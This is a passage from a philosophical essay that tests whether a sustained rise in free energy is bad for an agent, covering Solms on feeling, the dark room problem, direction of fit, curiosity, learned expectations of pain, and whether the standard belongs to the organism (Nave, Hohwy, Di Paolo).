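Free energy adds up errors from many sources, so a decrease in one can make up for an increase in another. Bodily needs can't make up for each other in this way. Solms and colleagues give the example of a thirst of 6 out of 10 and a sleepiness of 4 out of 10, for a total need of 10 out of 20. An animal that tracked only the total might sleep and consider that enough, and if it kept doing this, it would die of thirst. It also couldn't tell from the total whether to look for water or lie down.

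The same thing can happen with squared errors. Suppose that thirst and fatigue each produce an error of 3 with a precision of 1. Leaving aside the log terms, each contributes 4.5 to free energy, for a total of 9. The animal then sleeps until its fatigue error is 0, while its thirst error grows to 4. Free energy falls to 8 even though the animal is thirstier. Squaring limits the problem because it gives large errors disproportionately more weight. Free energy rises above 9 once the thirst error exceeds about 4.24.

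The argument therefore has to apply to each need separately. A rise in the part of free energy that comes from thirst is bad for the animal in one respect, and a fall in the part from fatigue is good for it in another. Solms makes a similar point by treating needs as categories. Ten units of hunger may outweigh ten units of fatigue only in some circumstances, or hunger may outweigh fatigue up to a certain level, after which fatigue outweighs hunger. He thinks this is why hunger and thirst feel different. The quality of the feeling identifies the need, so the animal can deal with one problem without computing its whole condition.

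Solms also says that every need contributes to a single goal, minimising free energy across the whole organism. The needs can still be kept separate, because in his equations each error drives its own correction, in proportion to its precision. But the sum doesn't determine how much weight thirst should get relative to fatigue. In Solms's account precision sets these weights, but precision measures how *reliable* a signal is rather than how urgent the need is. A clear sign of slight thirst should not outrank an unclear sign of suffocation. For the ranking to serve survival, evolution or learning must have given the urgent needs high precision.

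An animal has to rank its needs because it can do only a few things at once. It can't eat and sleep at the same time, for example. According to Solms, the animal feels the need that ranks first, while its body regulates the others automatically. It loses water and burns sugar all day without being constantly thirsty or hungry. Needs inside the body almost always take priority over events outside it, but Solms's list of feelings also includes fear, rage, attachment and play. A frightened animal freezes or flees by instinct, although it has to learn what to fear.

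### Value that nobody feels

Value comes before feeling in Solms's account. By correcting blood pressure, for example, the body treats some pressures as better than others, and the person notices nothing. Solms says that values of this kind could remain purely quantitative, like the fact that 10 is more than 9. They carry only a potential for pleasure and displeasure. (If correcting a departure is enough for unfelt value, a thermostat might have it too, unless the standard has to belong to the system itself.)

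He thinks that feeling begins, by degrees, when an organism has to rank several needs in situations that it can't predict. He allows that evolution could in principle have produced an enormous set of rules for ranking needs in every predictable situation, but these wouldn't help when the consequences of a choice are unpredictable. The organism then has to judge how it is doing as it goes along.

Solms and colleagues illustrate this with a burning building. People normally breathe without making decisions about it. In a room full of carbon dioxide, ordinary breathing would soon be fatal, and someone who has never been in a fire has no reflex or instinct to guide her out. Her need for oxygen becomes conscious as air hunger. She feels worse if she goes upstairs and the air is worse, and feels relief if she goes downstairs and the air is better. Without feeling, Solms argues, people would move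 about at random and very few would get out.

The example gives good reason to think that she needs a continuous measure of how she is doing, but not that she has to *feel* it. A robot with an oxygen sensor could also turn round on the stairs when the reading dropped. Solms concedes that an unfelt process could conceivably do the same job, but replies that many animals use legs to get about even though getting about doesn't necessarily require them. His claim is therefore about how vertebrates actually solve the problem, so evidence from the brainstem is more relevant to it than thought experiments.

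None of the seven steps mentions feeling, so the argument about what is bad for an agent could succeed even if this account of feeling failed. The strength of a feeling is also a poor guide to how bad a situation is. Solms holds that learning turns problems people feel their way through into ones they handle automatically. He expects someone who has escaped one fire to be less uncertain in the next, but the second fire may be just as dangerous.

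### A rise in free energy without new danger

Step 5 assumes that free energy stays close to surprise. Poor inference widens the gap between them because it moves the agent's beliefs further from the exact posterior without changing the surprise.

The shivering example shows how large the effect can be. When the animal is warm and not shivering, its surprise is 0.186 nats. If a fault in its inference then makes it certain that it is cold, its free energy rises to −ln(0.1 × 0.2), or 3.912 nats, although nothing has happened to its body. This is more than twice the 1.772 nats of an animal that is shivering and draws the correct conclusion.

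Solms's best reply is that false beliefs are dangerous too. An animal that is wrongly sure it is cold will lie in the sun and may overheat. The word "sustained" also strengthens his argument, because a healthy agent keeps revising its beliefs, and a brief mistake therefore raises its free energy only briefly. If free energy stays high, the agent either keeps meeting improbable observations or cannot correct itself, and it has reason to worry in both cases.

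The reply works best for beliefs that guide action to meet a need. If someone mistakes a bush for a dog on a hillside she doesn't intend to climb, her free energy rises but she is in no danger. Solms can exclude this case by counting only the free energy that concerns biological needs. He would find it harder to exclude agents whose beliefs are too simple in form to match the exact posterior. The gap between their beliefs and that posterior never closes, and it can widen when they move from a simple place to a complicated one that is just as safe.

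Step 5 should therefore claim only that a sustained rise in the free energy connected with a need is evidence of danger, which can be misleading. The agent may be unable to tell when it is misleading, because it can calculate free energy without knowing how much of it is surprise. If feeling follows free energy, a false alarm could feel just like a real one. False alarms are a problem for the claim about harm but not for the claim about feeling, since people do sometimes panic when they are safe.

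### An animal that is certain of harm

Solms usually treats departure from a set point and rising uncertainty as the same thing. In one sentence of the 2019 paper, he adds "increasing uncertainty" in brackets after mentioning the departure. Solms and Friston describe affect both as registering a departure and as "felt uncertainty". Departure and uncertainty often occur together, because an animal far from its normal state tends to be in unfamiliar conditions, where its predictions fail.

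An event can be bad for an animal even when the animal is certain it is coming. Suppose a rat receives a foot-shock after every tone. Once the rat has learned to predict the shock, it still hurts. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* treats punishments such as foot-shocks as surprising or unpredicted stimuli. This doesn't cover a shock that the rat has learned to predict, unless the rat also has a fixed expectation of being unhurt.

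Solms and Friston give a formula in which expected free energy equals −½ log ω, where ω is precision. If precision rises from 1 to 100, expected free energy falls by 2.303 nats. As the rat learns exactly when the shock will come and how strong it will be, its forecast becomes more precise, so by this formula its expected free energy falls. Solms and Friston hold that an expected decrease "just is 'good'", which leads to the absurd conclusion that the rat's situation is getting better.

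The usual definition of expected free energy avoids this result by adding risk to ambiguity. In the version that *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference* describes, risk is the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes. Ambiguity is zero if the rat can always tell whether it has received a shock. Suppose the rat's preferences assign a probability of 0.99 to no shock and 0.01 to a shock.

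| What the rat predicts after the tone | Uncertainty about the shock | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|
| A shock with probability 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.614 |
| A shock for certain | 0 | 4.605 |

As the rat learns, its uncertainty disappears, but its expected free energy nearly triples. Certain harm now counts as worse than possible harm, as it should. The reply succeeds because it makes the shock bad for being contrary to the rat's preferences. Solms therefore can't use it and also maintain that uncertainty makes a situation bad.

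In the 2022 talks, Solms and colleagues offer another answer: whether increasing precision is good or bad depends on which signal the animal is confident about. Growing confidence in a prediction is good because things are turning out as expected, while growing confidence in an *error* is bad because they are not. The error also makes the animal less confident in its current plan, so the rat is sure about the shock but unsure how to respond.

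This is plausible while the rat still has some chance of finding a way out. It is less plausible for a rat that has learned that nothing it does makes any difference, because it isn't uncertain about what to do. It also doesn't fit the overheated mammal on a familiar path to the river, which is fully confident in its plan but still too hot. Uncertainty about what to do doesn't measure what is wrong in either case.

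Solms could cover all these cases by saying that departure from a set point makes a state bad for the animal, while uncertainty about what to do determines whether the animal feels it. High blood pressure would then be bad but unfelt, and suffocation in a strange building would be bad and felt. This agrees with what he says about unfelt value. But it also implies that a rat certain of a shock it can't avoid should feel rather little, because it has no choice for a feeling to guide. If people who know exactly what is coming dread it more than people who have to guess, this account is wrong about feeling, though it could still be right about harm.

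## Whether what an agent expects is what is good for it

Active inference treats the states an agent expects as the states it prefers, and according to the argument from survival, these states are also good for it. But people expect many things that harm them, and some unexpected events benefit them. Critics of the theory usually begin with the example of a dark room.

### The dark room

An agent in a dark, silent room with a comfortable chair receives much the same signals from one hour to the next, so it can predict them almost perfectly. If its only aim were to avoid surprise, it should stay. If low surprise were also what is good for an agent, the room would be one of the best places it could be. But people don't seek out such rooms, and most would find several days in one unbearable.

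Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, dispute the obvious answer that the agent would get hungry and leave. They argue that an agent of this kind should avoid hunger only if hunger increases its prediction error, and hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein's forecast for himself, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die", which would be correct throughout if he stayed in the room.

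Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the puzzle in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, thinks the objection confuses the entropy of the signals with their surprise under the agent's model. In a dark room the entropy is close to zero, but the surprise can still be high. If a model gives darkness a probability of 0.05 at any moment, each moment in the dark has a surprise of −ln 0.05, or 3.00 nats, however constant the signal is. For a cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99, the surprise is only 0.01 nats, and Friston points out that such animals exist. Humans expect richer surroundings, so they find the room surprising and leave.

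The philosopher Jakob Hohwy takes the same view. In *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, Fisher and Hohwy (2024) think the complaint is easy to dismiss, because a model may or may not include dark rooms among the agent's characteristic states. In earlier work, Hohwy wrote that what it takes to maintain homeostasis determines which states we expect.

This explains how an agent that minimises surprise could leave the room, but the explanation now depends mostly on the agent's model. Thornton, the information theorist, illustrates the problem with four robots that film football matches. All of them minimise surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently. When they see a patch of pink pixels, one robot moves about to sharpen the edge of the patch and crashes into a barrier. Another does nothing, because it models images as made up of blobs. A third wanders off until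 it finds a tartan flag, whose pattern it considers probable. The last recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Minimising surprise is consistent with all four responses, so the principle doesn't predict any of them. Thornton concludes that the principle is true by definition if theorists can choose any model, and that if they can't use a model at all, it sends agents into dark rooms.

Friston replies that natural selection chooses the model, because the robot with the lowest average surprise in its environment is the one that would survive. He accepts that this is a tautology and compares it to one in evolutionary theory, where animals exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist. The philosopher Clark objects that many species live in the same wood in different ways, so he isn't sure what "optimal" can mean there. Friston answers that one could rank them by their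 average surprise. But even a successful ranking would show only which creatures last, and selection does not always favour what is good for the individual, as when an octopus starves while guarding her eggs.

### A theory that could fit any behaviour

Sun and Firestone accept that Friston's reply explains why the agent would leave the room, but they think it may leave the theory without content. They compare it to a dispute between the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by reinforcement, and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them. Skinner explained this by saying that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this was either false or too flexible to be informative, because it could be applied to any behaviour.

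Sun and Firestone see the same dilemma in the explanation that we predict we won't linger in dark rooms. If people don't make such predictions, the explanation is false. If theorists can attribute to people whatever predictions match their behaviour, they can also say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still, and no behaviour could count against the theory. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, make a related criticism of predictive processing, the wider family of theories in which the brain works by minimising prediction error. They think it has so many adjustable parts that it is a computational framework rather than a unifying theory.

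Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that the predictions aren't arbitrary. An organism gets its initial expectations from its body and the conditions it needs to live. For example, it expects an adequate level of blood sugar, and continues to expect it even during a famine. They call these predictions optimistic. Once a researcher has specified the organism, its environment and these starting expectations, everything else has to follow from minimising long-term prediction error, so the theory could be wrong about what the organism does. They add that ordinary explanations are often circular too, such as saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable.

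In response, Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, add to the room a drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs, and call the result the Homeostatic Room. It fulfils every bodily expectation, but they doubt that anyone would stay. A defender could say that people also expect to see their friends and go hiking. But which predictions count as optimistic depends on what a person wants. An optimistic ascetic might predict a day of solitary meditation, while someone else would predict a feast. Sun and Firestone conclude that calling a prediction "optimistic" reintroduces the desires the theory was supposed to replace.

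The charge of triviality is weakest for needs such as regulating temperature. Physiologists can find a mammal's set point by measuring when it begins to sweat or shiver and which temperatures kill it, without watching whether it goes into the shade. A prediction based on that set point could fail, for example if an overheated mammal with no other pressing need ignored the shade next to it. Nobody has a comparable way to measure an agent's expectation of giving to charity without observing whether it gives.

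### Expectations that the world has to fit

When a prediction and the world disagree, an agent can change either one. People should change their beliefs to fit the world, whereas to satisfy a desire they have to change the world. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Predictive processing treats both beliefs and desires as predictions. In Clark's example, wanting a glass of water is predicting that one is drinking it, which produces an error that drinking removes. Sun and Firestone ask why a thirsty agent doesn't just predict that it won't drink, since that would be easier.

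The usual answer is that an agent barely revises a prediction that has high precision, so it can remove the error only by acting. The cold animal from earlier shows how this works and what is wrong with it. Its sensors read 35 °C with a precision of 1, and its set point is 37 °C. The table shows its best estimate of its temperature for three levels of precision on the set point.

| Precision of the set point | Best estimate | Gap between estimate and reading |
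|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 35.2 °C | 0.2 °C |
| 1 | 36.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| 9 | 36.8 °C | 1.8 °C |

The gap between the animal's estimate and its sensor reading is the error that drives action. With a weak set point, the animal trusts its sensors about how cold it is but does almost nothing to warm itself, whereas with a strong one it acts nine times as hard but believes it is nearly warm. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that minimising the mismatch between expectation and reality does not explain important parts of behaviour. *Active inference and speech motor control* applies their criticism to movement. A single prediction can serve as a belief or a goal, but not both at once, and someone reaching for a cup needs to know where her hand is and where it should go.

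Van de Cruys and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving different predictions different functions. Precise predictions about signals from the muscles and joints produce movement, and the model also contains expectations about when to act and when to revise.

A prediction can also be too fixed. If "I drink when I'm thirsty" were impossible to revise, a thirsty person would drink water they knew was contaminated, and nobody could keep a religious fast. Adding exceptions to the prediction doesn't solve this, because nobody is born knowing about religious fasts, and a prediction with enough exceptions only describes what people do. Klein argues in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that solutions to the dark room problem within predictive coding either conflict with the evidence or require an unmanageable amount of computation. He thinks the free energy principle might avoid this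 dilemma, but only as a highly idealised model that isn't literally true.

Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that no expectation permanently takes priority over the others. During a hunger strike, the striker's political expectations temporarily have higher precision than her bodily ones, so she fulfills the expectation with the most weight while her body deteriorates. This explains how she can refuse food, but the theory then no longer guarantees that an agent's strongest expectations are about what keeps it alive.

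Some predictions have no tendency to fulfil themselves. Sun and Firestone describe someone who expects to drink too much on a night out, so she takes less cash and warns her friends to keep an eye on her. If predicting something made people bring it about, she would drink more and her friends would encourage her. Similarly, people who expect a stock market crash don't try to cause one.

*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) argues that two different theories are both called predictive processing. In the older one, action comes from fixed optimistic expectations. The newer one uses expected free energy, and its agents store their preferred outcomes separately from their beliefs. A typical program has one table for how hidden states produce observations, another for how actions change the hidden states, and a third for preferred observations. The paper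 imagines an agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue wherever it goes. It learns to expect blue and still prefers red. Similarly, the drinker can predict that she will drink too much while preferring not to.

Junker and colleagues conclude that preferred outcomes work as desires. They guide the agent's choices, the world has to fit them, and learning about the world doesn't change them. Friston and others call them prior beliefs, but a "belief" in their technical sense can be either something that has to fit the world or something the world has to fit. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* supports Junker and colleagues' conclusion. An agent without preferences reaches its minimum of free energy when its beliefs fit the world, while an agent with preferences also has to bring about what it prefers.

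If preferred outcomes are goals, the theory still puts goals and information on one scale, so an agent can decide when to stop looking for food and start eating. It also shows how the agent could find a plan that serves both. But it doesn't explain why the agent has these goals, and it can't account for the mind with a single kind of state. Junker and colleagues present this as a choice between simplicity and scope.

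The claim that an expected rise in free energy is bad for the agent also changes. It now means roughly that it is bad for an agent to be less likely to reach its goals, or more uncertain about them. Many people who have never heard of free energy would agree, but only about agents whose goals are good for them.

### Curiosity and play

An agent could leave the dark room every day for the same meal in the same kitchen. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* therefore separates the question of why agents avoid empty surroundings from why they look for new ones. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) address curiosity in *Curious Inferences*, another reply to Sun and Firestone. They argue that an agent that must predict well over a long time needs to learn about its environment, so it accepts more error now to have less later. Expected free energy represents this with its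 term for information gain.

The information gain term also distinguishes error an agent can learn to reduce from noise. Suppose an agent can sit in the dark, watch a screen that flickers at random, or open a box that is equally likely to contain either of two objects. The information gain is zero in the dark, where the agent has nothing to find out. It is also zero for the screen, because the agent can't predict the flickers but learns nothing about anything else from them. Opening the box gains the agent ln 2 (about 0.693) nats of information. Other things being equal, the agent opens the box, and once it knows what is inside, it has nothing more to learn from the box.

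Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that people also prefer rich surroundings because they expect to reduce their errors there. This could explain some play. Children have no errors left to reduce in a game they have mastered and make no progress in one that is far too difficult, so they should prefer a game of intermediate difficulty.

Whether curiosity follows from the theory depends on which quantity the agent minimises. In their letter, Seth and colleagues write that the terms that promote exploration arise naturally from the mathematics and that nobody added them separately. This is true if one starts from expected free energy. But three of the letter's four authors had argued that same year, in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, that expected free energy doesn't follow from minimising free energy. If they were right, theorists added curiosity to the theory when they chose expected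 free energy as the quantity to minimise.

Sun and Firestone also ask how far ahead the agent is supposed to look. Seth and colleagues refer only to "long temporal horizons", which could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, notes that a long-run answer is no help when a lion is approaching.

Some activities don't seem to improve a person's predictions over any period. People replay songs they know by heart, and a terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip although she has little future left to predict. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. A theorist could include the song or the trip among a person's preferred outcomes, but this would only record that the person wants it.

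Fisher and Hohwy give a different explanation of why an agent leaves the dark room. Agents learn that conditions change, so the longer one sits in the room, the less certain it becomes about the room. It eventually leaves to become more certain again. This could explain why someone gets up to check the heating, but the patient isn't travelling to restore certainty. Her trip is also a problem for the premise that survival is what is good for an agent, since it may be very good for her without prolonging her life.

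### When people come to expect harm

A woman who has been in pain for years has good evidence that tomorrow will hurt too. Suppose her learned model gives a painful day a probability of 0.95. The surprise is then 0.05 nats for a painful day and 3.00 nats for a day without pain. If surprise under this model measured what is bad for her, a day without pain would be worse for her than a painful one, and her situation would have improved over the years just because she had learned to expect pain.

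Fisher and Hohwy accept that an agent's expectations can be harmful. They describe all thinking in active inference as wishful, but in a neutral sense in which one can "wish for doom and gloom" and then look for observations that confirm it. For example, someone who expects rejection may stay at home, meet nobody and take this as proof. Fisher and Hohwy therefore reject "optimism" as a general term for self-fulfilling expectations.

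A defender of the claim about value can answer that bodily expectations are innate and can't be revised. However long the woman's pain lasts, she still has an inherited expectation of a body without pain, so an error remains. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that some homeostatic predictions have a high precision from birth. But relief lowers her free energy only if the innate expectation also outweighs the learned one.

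Suppose she rates her pain from 0 to 10. Her innate expectation is 0, with a precision of 1, and her learned expectation is 7. As before, ignoring the log terms, each expectation adds half its squared error times its precision to her free energy.

| Precision of the learned expectation | Free energy at a pain of 7 | Free energy with no pain | Pain with the lowest free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24.5 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
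| 4 | 24.5 | 98.0 | 5.6 |

Complete relief removes three-quarters of her free energy when the learned expectation is weak but quadruples it when that expectation is strong, although the innate expectation is the same in both cases. The defender can reply that this rise would be temporary, because she would learn to expect relief if it lasted, and the argument from survival is only about sustained rises. That reply works if relief comes by itself and continues, but not if it depends on what she does, because an agent that acts to lower its free energy would resist the change before it had time to learn from it. The hunger striker shows that innate expectations don't always have the greater weight.

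Innate expectations don't cover every kind of harm. A severely depressed person can have a normal temperature and normal blood sugar. Solms includes attachment and play among the inherited needs, so prolonged isolation might count as a departure from what a person innately expects, but physiologists can't measure a set point for company as they can for temperature. Innate expectations can also be harmful themselves. For example, a strong appetite for sugar, which was useful when sugar was scarce, is dangerous when sugar is cheap.

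In *How mood tunes prediction*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2020) describe depression as a disturbance in what a person expects her own efforts to achieve, rather than in a bodily set point. They think a mood summarises how well someone has been doing at reducing expected free energy, and adjusts how well she expects to do in future. They use this to explain the loss of hope and pleasure in major depression, in which no project seems worth pursuing.

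This explains how depression can continue while the body's needs are met, which innate bodily expectations don't explain. If a person expects nothing to help, she will try fewer things and have fewer chances to find out that she is wrong. The account also fits a remark by Van de Cruys and colleagues that depression seems to go with greater realism and less motivation. If they are right about realism, accurate predictions are no sign that things are going well for the person making them.

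More optimism doesn't always help. Fisher and Hohwy cite research in which optimism helped maintain people's immune response under stress, but when the stress lasted more than a week, optimists had a weaker response than pessimists. Fisher and Hohwy suggest that optimists keep engaging with a problem even when they can't overcome it.

The account of mood needs fixed expectations, however. If someone expects to fail and does fail, she has made hardly any error, so she has little to reduce and there is no reason for slow progress to be bad. Her low mood indicates something bad only if an error persists, measured against something she still expects. Kiverstein and colleagues provide a fixed expectation by describing an optimum, the organism's flourishing in its environment, and saying that the organism senses how far it is from that optimum.

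They also say that the outcomes an organism expects depend on its bodily make-up and on the environment in which it grows up. A neglected child may learn to expect neglect and predict what happens in her household very well. The household is still bad for her, but explaining why requires a standard of flourishing that doesn't come from what she has learned to expect.

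## Whether the standard belongs to the agent

A thermostat set to 20 °C switches the heating on when the room is at 17 °C, but nobody thinks that 17 °C is bad for the thermostat. The standard belongs to the people in the house, who could change it to 15 °C without harming the device. If free energy is also just a standard that an observer applies, then a rise in an animal's free energy is no worse for the animal than a cold room is for the thermostat.

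### Anything with a boundary

Friston's general argument depends on the Markov blanket, which separates a system's internal states from the external states around it. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For someone who knows the state of the blanket, the inside and the outside must be statistically independent:

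p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

If a cell's membrane is its blanket, a researcher who knew the exact state of the membrane could learn nothing more about the surroundings by examining the inside of the cell.

The argument also assumes that the system reaches a steady state, in which its condition keeps changing but the probability of finding it in each condition stays the same. *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) traces how Friston gets from these two assumptions to a system that appears to preserve itself. A condition the system often occupies has a high probability and therefore a low surprise, so a system that keeps returning to such conditions appears to be keeping its surprise low.

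Neither assumption is limited to living things. A stone has a surface, and its condition hardly changes. Two pendulum clocks can come to swing in step, and a theorist could describe each as predicting the other, although the coupling between them is a simpler explanation. Di Paolo and colleagues report Kirchhoff and Froese's worry that Friston's argument implies minds nearly everywhere. They add that Friston recognised in 2013 that minimising entropy is not enough to distinguish an organism from a petrified stone.

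A stone that never leaves one condition has a surprise close to zero, lower than any animal can achieve. A defender can say that surprise is relative to each system's own model, so ranking stones against animals makes no sense. But even without the ranking, the stone still has a standard of its own and meets it perfectly.

It is also unclear who decides where the system ends. Di Paolo and colleagues quote a similar exercise that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described in 1962. A large system with fixed laws runs until it settles, and someone then divides what remains into two parts, calling one "organism" and the other "environment". The organism will be remarkably good at surviving disturbances from the environment, but the labels could have been swapped. The labels on either side of a Markov blanket can also be swapped, because the equation above stays the same if "internal" and "external"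 change places. The equation therefore gives no more reason to attribute a standard to a sheep than to the weather around it.

In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston defends describing a brain "as if" it were making inferences. He says the phrase refers to a mathematical equivalence, which allows more than one interpretation. For an astronomer, the moon moves exactly as a spherical body would, though anyone landing on it needs to know about the craters. He argues that inference can likewise exactly describe the activity of large groups of neurons. This is a good reply to the charge that the description is only a loose approximation. But if inference is one of several equally exact interpretations, its exactness can't show that the brain has anything at stake.

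### Regulation without feeling

Solms responds to the thermostat example by arguing that feeling requires more than regulation. It begins when a system has to rank several needs in situations it can't predict. A thermostat regulates one variable and has nothing to rank, so on his account it feels nothing.

This doesn't answer the question about value, because Solms thinks value can exist without feeling, as in the regulation of blood pressure. If high blood pressure is bad for a person but a cold room isn't bad for a thermostat, something other than regulation must explain the difference, since both involve regulation.

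Solms could say that value exists only for beings that feel. High blood pressure that a patient doesn't notice would then still be bad for her, because she can suffer and enjoy things. This answer excludes thermostats, but it also excludes bacteria, and it reverses his view that value comes before feeling.

Alternatively, he could say that blood pressure reflexes help to preserve the body they belong to, while a thermostat regulates a room for somebody else. This fits his list of what a system needs in order to resist dispersal: a boundary, a way to register threats and a way to counteract them. But a laptop has all three, and it senses its processor's temperature and runs a fan before the heat damages it. Most people would still say overheating is bad for the laptop's owner rather than for the laptop.

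### Organisms that have to rebuild themselves

The free energy principle extends an older tradition that explained both guided missiles and animals by feedback that keeps something stable when outside forces disturb it. The philosopher Kathryn Nave bases her criticism of Friston on a difference between machines and organisms. In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), which New Books Network summarises, she argues that organisms are inherently unstable and continually produce themselves through metabolism. An undisturbed missile stays intact, but an animal begins to decay within hours if its metabolism stops.

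Nave's doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat*, uses an idea from Montévil, Moreno and Mossio called closure among constraints to describe the kind of system she has in mind. A constraint here is a structure that directs a flow of energy or matter. Blood vessels, for example, direct the flow of blood, which carries oxygen to the cells that repair the vessels. A network has closure when its constraints depend on one another in this way. A laptop lacks closure because, although its fan protects its processor, the processor can't make a new fan.

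This is a reason to think that the standard belongs to the organism. People can change a thermostat's set point without harming the thermostat, but they can't decide that an animal will do without oxygen and leave it unharmed, because it needs oxygen to keep up the activity that makes it an animal.

According to Penguin Random House's description of the book, Nave criticises the principle that a living system survives by consistently showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. A stone keeps to the same pattern without effort. A defender could reply that an organism's likely states include eating and repairing itself, so its free energy would rise if it stopped. A steady state can include regular activity, such as a heartbeat. On this reply, a rise in free energy can still be a sign of danger. But the model would have to expect those states because the organism needs to rebuild itself,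 so the standard would come from that need rather than from the states' probability.

The dried eggs of brine shrimp are a difficult case for Nave's view. They show no detectable metabolism, can last for years and hatch when someone adds water, so they resemble the laptop in the drawer. Nave could answer that a dry egg isn't acting at all and will have to rebuild itself as soon as it is wet. A candle flame is also difficult, because it melts the wax that feeds it and so depends on its own activity, as an animal does. Friston's theory excludes flames because they have no Markov blanket, but it has trouble excluding stones, which Nave's view excludes easily. Her best answer about the flame is that it makes neither the wick nor the candle, so it has no network of constraints that maintain one another.

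Nave acknowledges in her thesis that the failure of the free energy framework would not prove the rival view right. Supporters of the rival view would also have to show why the difference between organisms and machines makes only organisms agents. They would still need the premise that survival is good for the agent, which Nave's account makes more plausible by limiting it to systems that exist only through their own activity.

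The bookseller The Nile quotes a review in the journal *Perception* that called Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* "timely and incisive", but booksellers tend to choose favourable quotations. The philosopher Matteo Colombo reviewed the book in *Kathryn Nave's A Drive to Survive* (2025). He had already criticised the free energy principle in *First principles in the life sciences*, written with Cory Wright, which argued that the principle's scope and its status as knowledge are unclear.

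### Standards that change

Di Paolo and colleagues criticise the principle from the enactive approach, which holds that organisms produce themselves and make sense of the world by acting in it. They point out that a crystal forming in a solution organises itself and then persists, but does not go on producing the processes that formed it. They also argue that Friston's systems have a Markov blanket only because theorists assume one, whereas a cell has to make its own membrane.

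Their main objection is that the probabilities in a steady state never change, while a person's history includes learning to walk, acquiring a trade and recovering from injuries. Such events can change a person's standards as well as her condition. For example, a potter learns what counts as well-prepared clay by working with it, and had no such standard before.

A defender could describe a life as a series of switches between steady states. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that if the switches occur with fixed probabilities, then everything a person does is routine, which is false of someone learning to drive. If the probabilities aren't fixed, the theory doesn't explain what sets off a switch, or which standard applies during it, when free energy isn't guaranteed to fall. They call the two approaches incompatible as they stand, but they don't claim to have proved that the principle can't be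 revised to deal with history.

The objection matters more for the idea that a sustained rise in free energy is bad than it does for temperature, because a mammal's set point stays nearly the same throughout its adult life. An infant who gives up crawling for walking will fall many times a day for months. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) argue in *What Drives the Brain?* that disorganisation allows a living system to reorganise itself in ways nobody could have specified beforehand. If they are right, some long periods of error are necessary for development and not a sign that something is wrong.

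Di Paolo and colleagues also note that some outside influences reach the inside of an organism directly. Ionising radiation damages a cell's interior without acting through its sensory states, so the cell could suffer serious harm before its free energy rises. They consider this a less serious problem for the principle than history is, because it depends partly on how each side defines "inside" and "outside".

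### Hohwy's defence

Hohwy (2020), in *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle*, argues that a self-organising system has a standard of its own because it exists. He treats the free energy principle as an analysis of what "exist" means for such a system, and so as needing no empirical evidence. On this analysis, a system exists as long as it keeps returning to the same or similar states, and when it dies or decomposes it disperses into others. Suppose a system could be in any of countless states but tends to visit only states 17 to 21. These states define its model, under which state 87 is surprising. In a changing world, the system must act to avoid states like 87, or it will eventually disperse. It can't find out within its limited life how often it would occupy every possible state, so it limits its surprise indirectly, by reducing free energy.

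Hohwy uses this to address a problem about learning. A learner can make mistakes only if there is a standard for getting things right. When a person trains a program by labelling thousands of pictures "dog" or "sheep", the person supplies the standard through the labels. Organisms have to learn mostly without labels. According to Hohwy, an organism's standard is the exact Bayesian posterior under its own model, and the organism improves by bringing its beliefs closer to that posterior. Because the organism must also gather evidence for this model in order to exist, its existence and its standard of correctness have the same source.

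This gives a reason to exclude the thermostat. Its designer worked out in advance what it should do at each temperature, so the standard is the designer's. Hohwy leaves open which systems the principle covers and mentions tornadoes as a disputed case. But he doesn't require an agent to have a metabolism, so he could attribute a standard to some systems that Nave would exclude.

His standard is mainly about belief, however. The shivering animal that updates its beliefs exactly has made no mistake, but it is still cold. To explain why being cold is bad for it, Hohwy would have to rely on the states that define its model, and he identifies those by how often the system visits them. But a state can be typical of an animal, and compatible with its survival, without being good for it. A caged bear that has paced for ten years is in that state more than almost any other, yet zookeepers take such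 pacing as a sign that something is wrong.

A standard also has to be one that an agent can fail to meet. Colombo and Wright note that writers have called the free energy principle both a natural law and an imperative. Of the two, an agent can violate only an imperative. If existing means minimising surprise, no existing system fails to do it. Hohwy can reply that minimising takes time, so a drowning animal, one of his examples of dispersal, still exists but is already failing. This makes failure possible, but it doesn't explain why the animal's end would be bad for it. Hohwy therefore gives a better account of who sets the standard than of why meeting it is good.

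### Whether persisting implies minimising free energy

Hohwy's analysis depends on the claim that anything that persists in a steady state must minimise free energy, and several researchers have questioned the mathematics behind this claim. Di Paolo and colleagues explain that one of these critiques, *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020), showed that the usual idea of a Markov blanket combines two separate conditions. The first is that the inside and the outside affect each other only through the blanket, and the second is the statistical independence in the equation above.

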